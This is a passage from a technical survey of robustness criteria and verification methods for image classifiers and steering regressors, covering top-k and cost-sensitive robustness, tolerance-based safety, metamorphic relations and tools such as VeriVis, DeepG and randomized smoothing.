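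The designers could instead make the machine act on the whole set. If the car brakes whenever "pedestrian" is in the top two, it still brakes when "pedestrian" and "plastic bag" swap places. Retention of "pedestrian" then guarantees that an attacker cannot stop the car from braking, and top-2 set robustness also guarantees that an attacker cannot make it brake by adding "pedestrian" to the top two. However, the car will brake for some plastic bags.

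Without a certificate, a longer list is not necessarily hard to corrupt. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019) introduced ordered attacks, which Paniagua and colleagues later extended to 20 labels. With full access to the network and 60 optimisation steps, they replaced the entire top 10 of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in 99.8 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for the earlier method. They replaced the top 20 in 25 percent of attempts on ResNet-50 and 92 percent on another network, DenseNet-121.

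An attacker can change top-k predictions without access to the network's internals. In *GSBA^K*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) do this by querying a classifier and reading only the probabilities it returns. They note that commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition give users top-k predictions.

These results are consistent with existing certificates, because the successful top-20 changes of Paniagua and colleagues had an average l2 norm of about 7.8 on DenseNet-121, far above the radius of 0.5 at which Jia and colleagues certified most ImageNet images for k = 5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would still alter each colour value by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

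### Deciding in advance which swaps are harmless

If a label's rank doesn't indicate how harmful an error would be, people can specify which label swaps are harmless. Affinity robustness does this with groups of interchangeable labels. The hierarchical robustness of Ma and colleagues is a little looser, because it lets the set of top labels change as long as the new top-ranked label stays in the true label's broad category. They motivate it with a driving system, for which mistaking a pedestrian for a car is far more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus.

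Grouping labels excuses either both directions of a mistake or neither, so it can't allow a plastic bag to be labelled a pedestrian while forbidding the reverse. Yet mistaking a bag for a pedestrian is usually less harmful, since it causes only needless braking. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, handle this difference with a cost matrix C, in which the entry C(i, j) is the harm done when an attacker turns an input of true class i into a prediction of class j, with zero meaning that the swap does not matter. An input of class i is cost-sensitive robust if no permitted change can produce any label j with C(i, j) > 0.

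The table applies the criteria to the running examples, using invented costs. "Pedestrian" and "plastic bag" are in separate groups, and all terriers are in the same group.

| Change of first label | Rank of new label before the change | 2-safety | 5-safety | Affinity robustness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian to plastic bag | 2 | allowed | allowed | violated | 10 |
| plastic bag to pedestrian | 2 | allowed | allowed | violated | 1 |
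| Norfolk terrier to Norwich terrier | 6 | violated | violated | allowed if the same six terriers stay on top | 0 |

Zhang and Evans also trained networks to resist the harmful swaps first. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they started from a network trained to resist all swaps equally, under input changes of up to 0.2 in the l-infinity norm. For 10.08 percent of the fours, the verifier could not rule out a swap to nine. Training against that one swap reduced this to 1.02 percent, and ordinary classification error fell from 3.39 to 3.00 percent.

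Zhang and Evans also modelled a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Changing a digit to a larger one cost the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 cost 64, while other changes cost nothing. The average cost of the swaps that the verifier could not exclude fell from 2.245 to 0.947 per image. Such gains are easiest when few swaps matter, because the network can then give up protection against the others. They acknowledge that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are toy datasets with no obvious real costs.

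Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the idea to larger networks and medical images. Their classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Let p_A be the winning label's share of the vote, p_B the largest share of any harmful label, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the winning label is correct, no harmful label can win within an l2 radius of

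r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The ordinary certificate uses the runner-up's share for p_B, whether or not the runner-up is harmful. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the shares are 60 percent for "pedestrian", 35 percent for "cyclist" and 5 percent for "plastic bag". The ordinary radius is about 0.16. If the car treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, so that only the bag counts as harmful, the radius is about 0.47.

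On a CIFAR-10 task where only one confusion between classes counted as costly, Xin and colleagues certified 93.5 percent of the relevant images with an overall accuracy of 80.9 percent. Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4 percent, but its overall accuracy was 61.2 percent. For photographs of skin lesions, Xin and colleagues weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. At a radius of 0.5, their training method certified 34.4 percent of the cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.1 percent for the best method that ignored costs. Yet even before any attack, their model recognised only 41.3 percent of the malignant lesions, which the costs were meant to protect.

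Each row of a cost matrix corresponds to a true class, which is unknown after deployment, so a cost matrix has the same problem as a criterion that requires the true label to be retained. If the operator uses the predicted class instead and the model has already classified a malignant lesion as benign, the certificate limits only changes that would correct the error.

### Choosing the groups

Whether two labels are interchangeable depends on how they will be used. A bus and a car may be equivalent obstacles for the driving system of Ma and colleagues, but the difference is important for the traffic-light controller that Paniagua and colleagues describe, which gives public transport longer green phases. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts 365 kinds of scene into 60 private and 305 non-private ones, a division that makes sense for few purposes other than protecting privacy.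 Anani and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car that cannot settle on a precise label for a patch of the image could at least establish whether the patch is drivable. Drivability is a better basis for grouping labels than resemblance because it relates to what the car will do.

Leino and Fredrikson based their EuroSAT groups on the classes that models confused. A network trained for strict robustness rejected 39 percent of the highway images, and a relaxed top-3 network could certify 72 percent of the rejected images. Many of these showed a road through fields or near houses, and some rivers looked like roads. In their first grouping, each class therefore forms a group with "highway" and "river". That allows a certified set of "forest" and "highway", which may be fine for a rough land-use map. But someone watching for new roads in a protected forest needs to tell those two classes apart,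 and the criterion excuses confusing them.

A network trained for relaxed top-5 robustness on CIFAR-100 had no information about the dataset's 20 superclasses, but for 78 percent of the images it could certify, the stable set of labels lay within one superclass. Many of the label sets for the other 22 percent looked reasonable on inspection. A second network, trained with the superclasses as its affinity groups, could certify 34 percent of the images on which the first had failed to match a superclass.

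The 78 percent figure probably overstates how well the network found the groups, because a stable set with only one label always lies within a superclass. If half of the certified sets had one label, the share among the larger sets would be 56 percent. The superclasses also group labels by meaning, and one of them, "people", contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman, which a system that checks ages could not treat as interchangeable. The finding is good evidence that networks tend to confuse related things, but it doesn't show much about whether those confusions are safe.

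People therefore have to choose the groups, and the choice falls mostly to whoever deploys the system. Ma and colleagues use the categories that come with their datasets and note that users can define their own to deal with sensitive errors. A developer who can revise the groups after seeing the failures can excuse any failure by enlarging a group, just as they could by raising k. The groups or costs should therefore be fixed before testing by someone who knows what the system does with each label, and published with the results.

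## What staying within a tolerance requires of a regressor

The t-safety criterion of Pei and colleagues requires a regressor's output to stay within t of its original value, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t, for every altered input x′. The distance between two steering angles can be found by subtraction, whereas people have to judge whether two labels are interchangeable.

Pei and colleagues tested driving models with a tolerance of t = 0.1 and gave no unit. Their images came from a Udacity competition. *DeepTest* (2017), which describes a tool for testing driving models from the same competition, divides each steering angle by the maximum of 25 degrees. On that scale, a tolerance of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees.

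### The value to measure from

The formula measures distance from f(x), the model's own output on the unaltered input. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defends this choice for training. A penalty measured from the true value also penalizes a model that is wrong but stable, so it mixes accuracy with robustness.

Other work measures the output's distance from the true value y. *DeepTest* compares the model's steering angle on the altered image with the human driver's angle. *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) also defines robustness by the distance from y, although its attacker tries to move the output away from the model's clean prediction. If every output, including f(x), is within s of y, then any two outputs are within 2s of each other, so the model is t-safe with t = 2s.

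Randomized smoothing adds another possible reference. For a regressor, it typically replaces the base model f with g, the average of f's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, object to certificates that keep g(x′) close to f(x), because the deployed system outputs g(x). Suppose f(x) is 3.0 degrees, g(x) is 3.4 and t is 0.5. A certificate centred on f(x) keeps g(x′) between 2.5 and 3.5, so the deployed output may fall from 3.4 to 2.5, a drift of 0.9. Zhang and Frank therefore require |g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ t.

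### How to measure the distance

A relative tolerance requires |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ρ · |f(x)|, so ρ = 0.05 allows the output to change by up to 5 percent. This suits prices or travel times but fails for steering angles, because the permitted change shrinks to zero when the car drives straight.

How much a tolerance allows a prediction to change also depends on the scale of the output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) encodes steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road. With a tolerance of 0.001 on 1/r, a predicted radius of 1,000 metres may change to anything from a straight line to a radius of 500 metres, while a predicted radius of 20 metres has to stay between about 19.6 and 20.4 metres.

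*DeepTest* bases the tolerance on the model's own accuracy. The squared error on an altered image may be at most λ times the model's mean squared error on the original images. For λ = 5, this allows an error of about 18 degrees for Epoch, the least accurate of the three models tested, and 12.5 degrees for Rambo, the most accurate. A less accurate model is therefore allowed larger errors on the same road.

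Sometimes only errors in one direction are dangerous. A car's estimate of its braking distance may safely rise but should not fall far, which gives the one-sided requirement f(x′) ≥ f(x) − t. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) sets a stricter one-sided limit, measured from the true value, by requiring that the network never underestimate a known function on its domain. Pairing this network with one that never overestimates gives an interval that must contain the true value.

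If a model has several outputs, the criterion must specify whether to limit their changes separately or together. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues give each output its own tolerance, which avoids adding quantities in different units, such as degrees and metres per second. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, use models that predict the force on every atom in a molecule, and average the changes over the atoms. This average can hide a large change in the force on one atom. With 20 atoms, an average limit of 0.1 allows one force to change by 2.0 if the others stay the same.

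### Every altered input, or most of them

Several papers replace "for every x′" with a statement about probability, but the probabilities refer to different things. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues still consider every x′ in a ball, but they allow a randomized model to miss the tolerance some of the time. In a simulation, they require it to be within tolerance 80 percent of the time, so one answer in five may be wrong by any amount. The probability applies to each output separately, so a model with two outputs might have both within tolerance only 60 percent of the time.

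*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) draws pairs of nearby inputs at random and requires a limit on drift to hold for most of them. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) adds random noise to the inputs and averages the squared change in the output over a test set. If one output in a hundred changes by 20 degrees and the rest stay the same, the square root of that average is only 2 degrees.

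Such measures suit sensor noise, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Casadio and colleagues show that the difference can be large. They applied the tolerance criterion to the score vectors of small image classifiers, and random sampling found no violations. But for a network trained in the ordinary way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a verifier could confirm the criterion on only 0.5 percent of the images.

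### From drift to error

t-safety limits how far an output moves, and the error on the unaltered input determines where it starts. If the right answer y is the same for x and x′, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x′) − y| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − y| ≤ t + e,

where e is the error on the clean input. Suppose the correct angle is 10 degrees, the model outputs 13, and t is 2. The clean error is 3 degrees, so the error on any altered image is at most 5. The output can reach 15 degrees, where the error is exactly 5, or fall to 11, where it is 1.

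The same reasoning gives a lower limit of e − t, which is 1 degree here. A model whose clean error exceeds t therefore stays wrong on every altered input. After deployment, an operator doesn't know e for a new image and can only estimate it from test data.

For the driving models of Pei and colleagues, the clean error is the larger part of the sum. Their mean squared errors of 0.053 to 0.091 correspond to root-mean-square errors of 0.23 to 0.30, two to three times the tolerance t of 0.1. If every test image were t-safe, the root-mean-square error on altered images would be at most 0.33 to 0.40. Halving t would lower these limits by only 0.05.

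Schuchardt and colleagues found a similar imbalance for molecules. Their average limits on how much the predicted forces could change were 2 to 13 times smaller than the average test errors. But they considered only displacements of up to 2 femtometres, a fifty-thousandth of an ångström, so these small limits are not strong evidence of stability under larger displacements.

### Small steps that add up

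Suppose a camera records 20 further frames at dusk, each slightly darker than the one before, and the model is t-safe at every frame with t = 0.5 degrees. Each step can move the output by up to 0.5 degrees in the same direction, so the last output could differ from the first by 10 degrees. A monitor that compared each frame's output only with the previous one would not detect this drift. In general, n steps allow a drift of up to n · t.

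A t-safety guarantee at the first frame prevents this only if its parameter range includes the last frame. A guarantee for rotations of up to 2 degrees does not cover an image rotated by 2 degrees five times in the same direction.

Changes can also accumulate over several steps under k-safety with k above 1, but not under strict robustness, where the label may not change at any step. Under 2-safety, for example, the top label can change from leopard to jaguar in one step and from jaguar to cheetah in the next, even if cheetah ranked third on the original image.

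Drift is easier to control if the model has a Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Perturbations of size up to r then move the output by at most t = L · r. For example, if L is 4 degrees per unit of distance and r is 0.5, the output moves by at most 2 degrees. Along a chain of inputs, the drift is at most L times the distance between the first input and the last, however many steps the chain has.

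A t-safe model need not have a Lipschitz constant. For example, a model whose output jumps by 1 degree at the slightest input change and then stays there is t-safe with t = 1, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) makes the same distinction for a drone controller, where any counterexample to the tolerance property also violates the corresponding Lipschitz property, but not the other way round.

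The stricter Lipschitz condition can still be a useful training target. When Casadio and colleagues trained networks for it, the verifier confirmed the tolerance criterion on 100 percent of the clothing images and 97 percent of a set of traffic signs. Networks trained for the tolerance criterion itself reached only 65.8 and 24 percent. The verifier could not confirm the Lipschitz condition for any image on any of the networks.

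### When the right answer should change

The error bound assumes that altering the input does not change the correct output. Dimming a frame meets this assumption, but mirroring it turns a left bend into a right bend, so the correct steering angle changes sign. A model that predicts "10 degrees left" for both the original and the mirrored frame has no drift, but it steers off the road in the mirrored scene.

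Pei and colleagues applied reflection to classifiers but not to driving models, where they called the property "not realistic". A stronger reason to leave it out is that reflection reverses the sign of the correct steering angle, so a test that required the same angle would fail every good model on every bend.

The criterion can be corrected by adding a rule h_c for how the right output changes when the input changes by c:

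|f(T(x; c)) − h_c(f(x))| ≤ t for every c in C.

For reflection, h(y) = −y, while dimming has h(y) = y, which gives ordinary t-safety. Zhang and Frank test their method on a network that estimates the angle of a tilted handwritten digit. Turning the digit by c degrees should give h_c(y) = y + c, with differences measured around the circle so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart.

Software testers call this a metamorphic relation, a known relationship between a program's outputs on related inputs. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with sin(−i) = −sin(i), which lets a tester check a sine function without knowing any of its correct values. A relation may also specify only the direction of the expected change. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when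 day changes to night.

Schuchardt and colleagues give a precise version for transformations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations. In one example, a model uses drone footage to predict a path that should rotate with the image. They apply a small perturbation and a rotation to the input, undo the rotation in the output, and compare the result with f(x). They point out that without this correction, even the true function would count as non-robust.

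They also prove that ordinary t-safety is enough if the model's output always follows the rotation exactly, because undoing the rotation then leaves only the effect of the small perturbation. But the tester still has to know in advance how the right answer changes.

The correct steering angle for a shifted or rotated view of the road is partly a convention. When Bojarski and colleagues trained NVIDIA's DAVE-2 driving network on such views, they changed each steering label to one that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) instead uses a recovery distance of 10 metres. On a straight road, the correction for a view from 0.95 metres off centre is then arctan(0.95/10), or about 5.4 degrees.

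With t = 2 degrees, ordinary t-safety would fail a network that made this correction and pass one that kept driving straight. The corrected criterion accepts angles between 3.4 and 7.4 degrees. It therefore rejects the 2.7 degrees needed to recover over 20 metres, although that angle may be just as safe.

The difficulty is smaller for a model that predicts points on the road ahead, because geometry alone determines how the target points change when the camera moves or turns. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) moves the camera by up to 1 metre and turns it by up to 5 degrees, then recalculates the target points relative to the new camera position.

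### Which geometric tests needed the correction

Pei and colleagues did test driving models under four other geometric changes, always with the original angle as the reference. Three of these tests probably needed no correction:

- Rotating the image by up to 2 degrees about its centre resembles a slight sideways tilt of the camera, which leaves the course of the road almost unchanged.
- Shearing can imitate a car that is off centre, and *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) describes developers who sheared images for this purpose and changed the steering labels to match. But a shear of 0.01 moves the top row of a 100-pixel image by only about one pixel relative to the bottom row.
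- Scaling by 1 percent has a similarly small effect.

Horizontal shifts are a more doubtful test. Pei and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 10 pixels, and three of their four driving models used images only 100 pixels wide. If the camera's view spans 60 degrees, a 10-pixel shift looks like a turn of about 6 degrees relative to the road. Those three models were based on DAVE-2, whose developers had trained it to steer differently on such views. A network trained this way could fail the shift test by steering as it was trained to.

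The tester cannot determine the correct steering angle from the image alone, because the same shift could mean that the car has turned, which requires a correction, or that the camera has slipped on its mount, which does not. The tester has to specify which event the transformation represents.

*DeepTest* acknowledges that large rotations can change the correct steering angle. For simple transformations, it therefore counts violations only if the model's average error, measured against the original labels, stays close to its original level. This filter depends on the model under test. If the model fails badly on most transformed images, its average error rises and the filter discards the transformation. If the correct steering angle changes but the model's output does not, the error against the original labels stays low and the filter keeps the transformation.

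The developers checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of 6,339 to be false alarms. The rate was about 8 percent for the simple transformations, despite the filter, and under 2 percent for fog, rain and combined transformations.

### Degrees compared with ranks

A tolerance is expressed in the units of the regressor's output, so violations can be compared by size. If t is 2 degrees, drifts of 2.1 and 20 degrees both fail, but the second is the larger failure. A tester can therefore report the largest drift found, which is more informative than a pass or fail at one t. The closest equivalent for k-safety is the worst original rank of any label that a perturbation moves to first place, but that rank may not reflect severity, since a label ranked sixth can be harmless while one ranked second is dangerous.

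Pei and colleagues also found that violations fell fairly evenly as t increased, without the sharp first drop that they saw for k.

Even so, the same drift can be more dangerous in some situations than in others. If a car with 2.8 metres between its axles should be going straight, a 2-degree error at the front wheels puts it on a circle with a radius of about 80 metres. At 36 km/h, this produces a sideways acceleration of about 1.2 m/s², as in a gentle bend. At 108 km/h, the same angle would require about 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. A tolerance that depended on speed, or allowed less drift towards oncoming traffic, would reflect the danger more accurately.

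### A regressor that never changes its output

A regressor that outputs the same number for every input satisfies t-safety with t = 0, at every input and under every transformation. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses such a network, with all weights and biases set to zero, in a proof. A classifier that always gives the same label satisfies k-safety with k = 1. Levene and Harris conclude that measuring robustness makes sense only if the model fits the data well.

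A regressor that always outputs the same value can have a low average error. If the correct steering angle is 0 degrees in 90 percent of test frames and 10 degrees in the rest, a model that always outputs 0 has a root-mean-square error of only 3.2 degrees, yet it steers straight at every bend. Bojarski and colleagues included extra frames of curves in their training data to counter a bias towards driving straight, and a test set also needs enough curves to reveal that bias.

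Scaling down a model's outputs causes a milder version of the problem that is harder to notice. Halving all the outputs halves the largest drift, so a model that needed t = 4 now passes at t = 2, but it turns the wheel half as far as before. Halving the outputs would not help a model pass a relative tolerance, because the drift and the output shrink together.

The corrected criterion excludes some constant regressors. In the digit task, turning the image by 20 degrees must raise the output by about 20 degrees, so a constant output fails for any t below 20. But under reflection, a steering model that always outputs 0 still passes, because negating 0 gives 0.

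## Checking every image a transformation can produce

One way to verify k-safety or t-safety for an image is to run the model on every altered version of it. Rotating an image by any angle between −2 and 2 degrees can produce only finitely many images, even though there are infinitely many angles, because a stored image has whole-number pixel positions and whole-number colour values from 0 to 255. Two nearly equal angles often give exactly the same image after rounding. In 2017, Pei and colleagues used this observation to build VeriVis, a tool that generates every distinct image a transformation can produce over its parameter range and runs the model on each one.

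The procedures for k-safety and t-safety differ only in the final check, which uses only the model's outputs. A single run could determine safety for every k and t, because the smallest k for which the image is k-safe is the worst original rank of any label ranked first on a transformed image, and the smallest t for which it is t-safe is the largest drift.

### Critical parameter values

VeriVis replaces the continuous parameter range with a finite, increasing list of critical parameter values c₁, c₂, …, cₘ. For any c between two neighbours on the list,

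T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ) or T(x; c) = T(x; cᵢ₊₁).

Testing the listed values therefore tests the whole range. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each pixel, find every position it can move to and every value it can take.
2. For each of those outcomes, solve for a parameter value c that produces it, and keep c if it lies in the range.
3. Merge the values from all pixels into one sorted list.
4. Generate the image for each value on the list, run the model on it and check the criterion.

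Brightness is the simplest case. Rounding leaves only whole-number changes, so the critical values are the integers from −255 to 255, whatever the size of the image.

Rotation takes more work. In a 3 by 3 pixel image centred at (0, 0), the pixel at (1, 0) moves along a circle of radius 1 as the image turns. Its position rounds to (1, 0) until 30 degrees, when its height reaches 0.5 and it rounds to (1, 1). From 60 degrees it rounds to (0, 1). The corner pixels are further out and change position at about 24.3 and 65.7 degrees. These four angles split the range from 0 to 90 degrees into five intervals, so the image has at most five versions.

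In general, a pixel at (i, j) changes its rounded position when its circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns. If the crossing point is (i′, j′), the critical angle is

c = arccos( (i·i′ + j·j′) / (i² + j²) ).

Pei and colleagues print ij + i′j′ in the numerator, which must be a misprint, since it gives 64 degrees instead of 30 for the pixel at (1, 0).

The table lists the twelve transformations, the ranges Pei and colleagues tested, and their upper bounds on how the number of critical values grows with the number of pixels, n. The last two columns give the most values they had to check for a 224 by 224 pixel image and the average time per image on VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier.

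| Transformation | Range tested | Growth | Values to check | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smoothing | window of 2 to 10 pixels | n | 9 | 1.4 |
| Median smoothing | window of 2 to 10 pixels, odd sizes only | n | 4 | 1.1 |
| Erosion (local minimum) | window of 2 to 5 pixels | n | 4 | 1.1 |
| Dilation (local maximum) | window of 2 to 5 pixels | n | 4 | 1.1 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | constant | 32,512 | 225.3 |
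| Brightness | −100 to 100 | constant | 200 | 5.0 |
| Occlusion by a fixed mask | every position | n | 33,856 | 238.4 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | n² | 95,496 | 714.5 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | n³ | 250,000 | 1,863.5 |
| Scaling | factor of 0.99 to 1.01 | n² | 244,036 | 1,798.9 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | n | 400 | 8.6 |
| Reflection | three directions | constant | 3 | 1.1 |

The rotation count rises to 225,552 for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. (The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for that size, but in its detailed counts that number is for 224 by 224 pixels.) In practice the count grows with about the third power of the image's side, because the number of pixels grows with the square of the side and the number of lines each pixel crosses grows with its distance from the centre. This is slower than the bound of n², which grows with the fourth power of the side.

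### Violations in fifteen vision systems

Pei and colleagues applied VeriVis to six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial services and four driving models. For most tests, they picked ten images at random per transformation and set k = 1 and t = 0.1. The commercial services charged for each query and took 0.5 to 1 second to answer, so those tests covered only seven of the cheaper transformations.

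A t of 0.1 is 2.5 degrees if the models use the same scale as *DeepTest*, or about 5.7 degrees if they output radians. The *DeepTest* scale has a maximum of 25 degrees, but Pei and colleagues show examples in which the driving models output 38 and 44 degrees.

Every system had violations. The output of the driving model Rambo fell outside its tolerance at an average of 90 of the 200 brightness settings. In one case its steering output went from almost straight ahead to 25 degrees right. MobileNet's top label changed at an average of 23 brightness settings, and the top label from Google's service changed at an average of 82.

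The paper's best-known figure is that VeriVis could verify 31.7 percent of images on average. This is the mean of four results for MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images: 28.5 percent under median smoothing, 31.0 under dilation, 32.8 under reflection and 34.6 under erosion. The average therefore seems to describe one classifier under four transformations that take little compute. For the driving models, the paper reports the number of violations but not how many frames passed.

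The four shares for MobileNet are far below its accuracy of 70.7 percent. Its certified accuracy may be even lower, because some of the verified images may have a stable but wrong label. Reflection is a hard test, since two of the three reflections turn the picture upside down.

The time per image ranged from 0.3 seconds for average smoothing on Rambo to 1,863.5 seconds, about half an hour, for shear on VGG-19. Running the model took almost all of this time. Processing images in batches reduced VGG-19's time per prediction from 103.9 to 5.9 milliseconds.

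Pei and colleagues measured the effect of k on MobileNet and of t on one of the driving models based on DAVE-2, using ten images for each. Violations dropped sharply between k = 1 and k = 2 and then fell slowly, as one would expect if most violations are swaps between the first two labels. However, an image whose top two labels swap at 10,000 angles adds 10,000 violations at k = 1 and none at k = 2. A few such images could produce most of the drop, so it does not show how many images became safe.

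Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a search that follows the model's gradient. This ratio, too, counts every violating brightness value of an image, so it does not measure how many unsafe images the gradient search missed.

Where the violations lie matters more for testing. Under average smoothing, the model tended to fail at every window size above some threshold. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the brightness changes that caused failures, so a tester who tried only the brightest and darkest versions could miss violations in between, as happened with the fog tests of Ghalan and colleagues.

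Violations can also serve as training data. After Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on violating images, the number of violations on ten test images fell by up to 60 percent, even when the retraining images came from other photographs. They did not report how many images became fully safe.

### Limits of enumeration

The proof from a successful VeriVis run applies to one stored image, one transformation and one rounding method. It does not cover another photograph of the same scene. A camera tilted by 2 degrees captures new light, and the corners of its photograph show parts of the scene that are missing from a rotated copy of the stored image.

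The dependence on rounding can invalidate the proof. For changes in contrast, the critical values are fractions m/n, where m and n are pixel values. This list is complete if the software rounds every product down. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, a contrast factor of 1.003 raises all pixel values from 167 to 254 by one and leaves the others unchanged. The closest fractions on the list are 1, which changes nothing, and 255/254 (about 1.004), which raises every value from 127 to 254 by one. VeriVis would therefore never test the image that 1.003 produces, which the proof has to cover even though the difference is tiny.

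Interpolation is a larger problem. The rotation analysis assumes that each pixel moves to the nearest whole-number position. Most image software instead uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, so pixel values change gradually with the angle. If the software then rounds these values to whole numbers, the set of images is still finite but much larger. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each passed through 60 levels during the rotation, the rotation could produce about nine million distinct images instead of 95,496. If the network receives unrounded values, listing the images is no longer practical.

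Combining transformations multiplies the number of critical values. Checking rotation and brightness together would require 95,496 × 200 images, or about 19 million, which VGG-19 would take about 31 hours to process at 5.9 milliseconds each. When Pei and colleagues combined smoothing, brightness and translation, they found more violations than they would have expected from multiplying the separate counts, so testing the transformations separately is not a substitute for testing them together.

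Unlike most proof methods, VeriVis runs the network itself, so rounding errors inside the network cannot make the verified model differ from the deployed one, provided both run on the same software and hardware. Enumeration is still a good method for transformations that produce a short list of images, such as whole-pixel shifts.

### Bounding the images instead of listing them

Later methods enclose all the images in a larger set that a verifier can handle. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a tool that does this for bilinear interpolation. For each pixel, it finds two straight lines, one below and one above every value the pixel can take as the parameter changes.

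DeepG's example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the image rotates by between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG samples five angles, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, at which the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, where φ is the angle. The true curve might dip below this line between samples, so DeepG bounds how fast the curve can change and uses that bound to limit the dip to 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10, the sum of the two, gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is below the curve at every angle.

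A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right label for every image between the lines. This covers every angle, but also images that no rotation produces, because pixel values can vary independently within their bounds. The verifier can therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe, and success proves k-safety only for k = 1. The same enclosure works for a regressor if the verifier can bound the regressor's output.

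On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8 percent of the images that the network classified correctly. An earlier method, which gives each pixel a fixed interval, certified 28.4 percent. The network classified 71.2 percent of all the images correctly, so its certified accuracy with DeepG was about 62.5 percent.

These networks were specially trained. For digits shifted by up to 2 pixels in each direction, Balunović and colleagues certified only 12 percent of the images that an ordinarily trained network classified correctly, compared with 77 percent for a network trained on shifted images and adversarial pixel noise. Both networks were about 99 percent accurate on unaltered digits, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

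The lines fit more closely over a short range, so these methods usually split the range and prove each piece separately. Pieces that are too long make the verifier fail, and pieces that are too short waste time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, choose the length of each piece from the results of earlier ones. Their tool, VeeP, estimates the longest piece that the verifier can still prove and the speed at which it proves pieces of length δ. They model the speed as

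V(δ) = α · δ · exp(−β · δ),

where α and β come from the earlier steps. At first a longer piece covers more ground per second, but beyond δ = 1/β the extra computing time outweighs the gain. VeeP therefore picks the length with the highest predicted speed among those it expects the verifier to prove.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested VeeP on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, using networks that included an ImageNet classifier. With a 90-minute limit, VeeP proved on average 96 percent of the largest certifiable range and took 29 minutes. Splitting the range into equal pieces proved 73 percent in 62 minutes. VeeP's result is also more informative than a pass or fail because it shows how much lighting change the proof covers.

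### Smoothing over the transformation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies a different model, a classifier built by applying randomized smoothing to the transformation's parameter. The base model receives copies of the image that differ in, for example, brightness instead of pixel noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average probability across them.

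Suppose an attacker adds b to the brightness and the classifier adds a random amount ε. The total change is b + ε, so the attack only shifts the distribution of the random changes, and a small shift cannot alter the labels' average probabilities much. If ε is normally distributed, the ordinary radius formula for randomized smoothing gives the limit on |b|, with σ as the standard deviation of ε and bounds on the average probabilities in place of vote shares. With σ = 0.4 and bounds of 84 percent for the winning label and 16 percent for the runner-up, the formula certifies brightness changes of up to about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

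The argument requires that two successive changes be equivalent to one change of the same kind. Brightness changes meet this condition only if pixel values can go below 0 or above 255. Ordinary image files cut values off at those limits, and darkening a cut-off image does not restore the lost values. Li and colleagues certify these changes without the cut-off.

Rotation fails the condition because, with interpolation, turning an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 does not give exactly the same pixels as turning it by 15. Li and colleagues therefore go back to testing a finite list of angles, with a safety margin around each. They smooth the classifier with pixel noise, which gives it a certified l2 radius around each sampled image. They also compute M, the largest distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. If every sampled image keeps the original label and has a certified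 radius above M, the certificate covers all angles in between.

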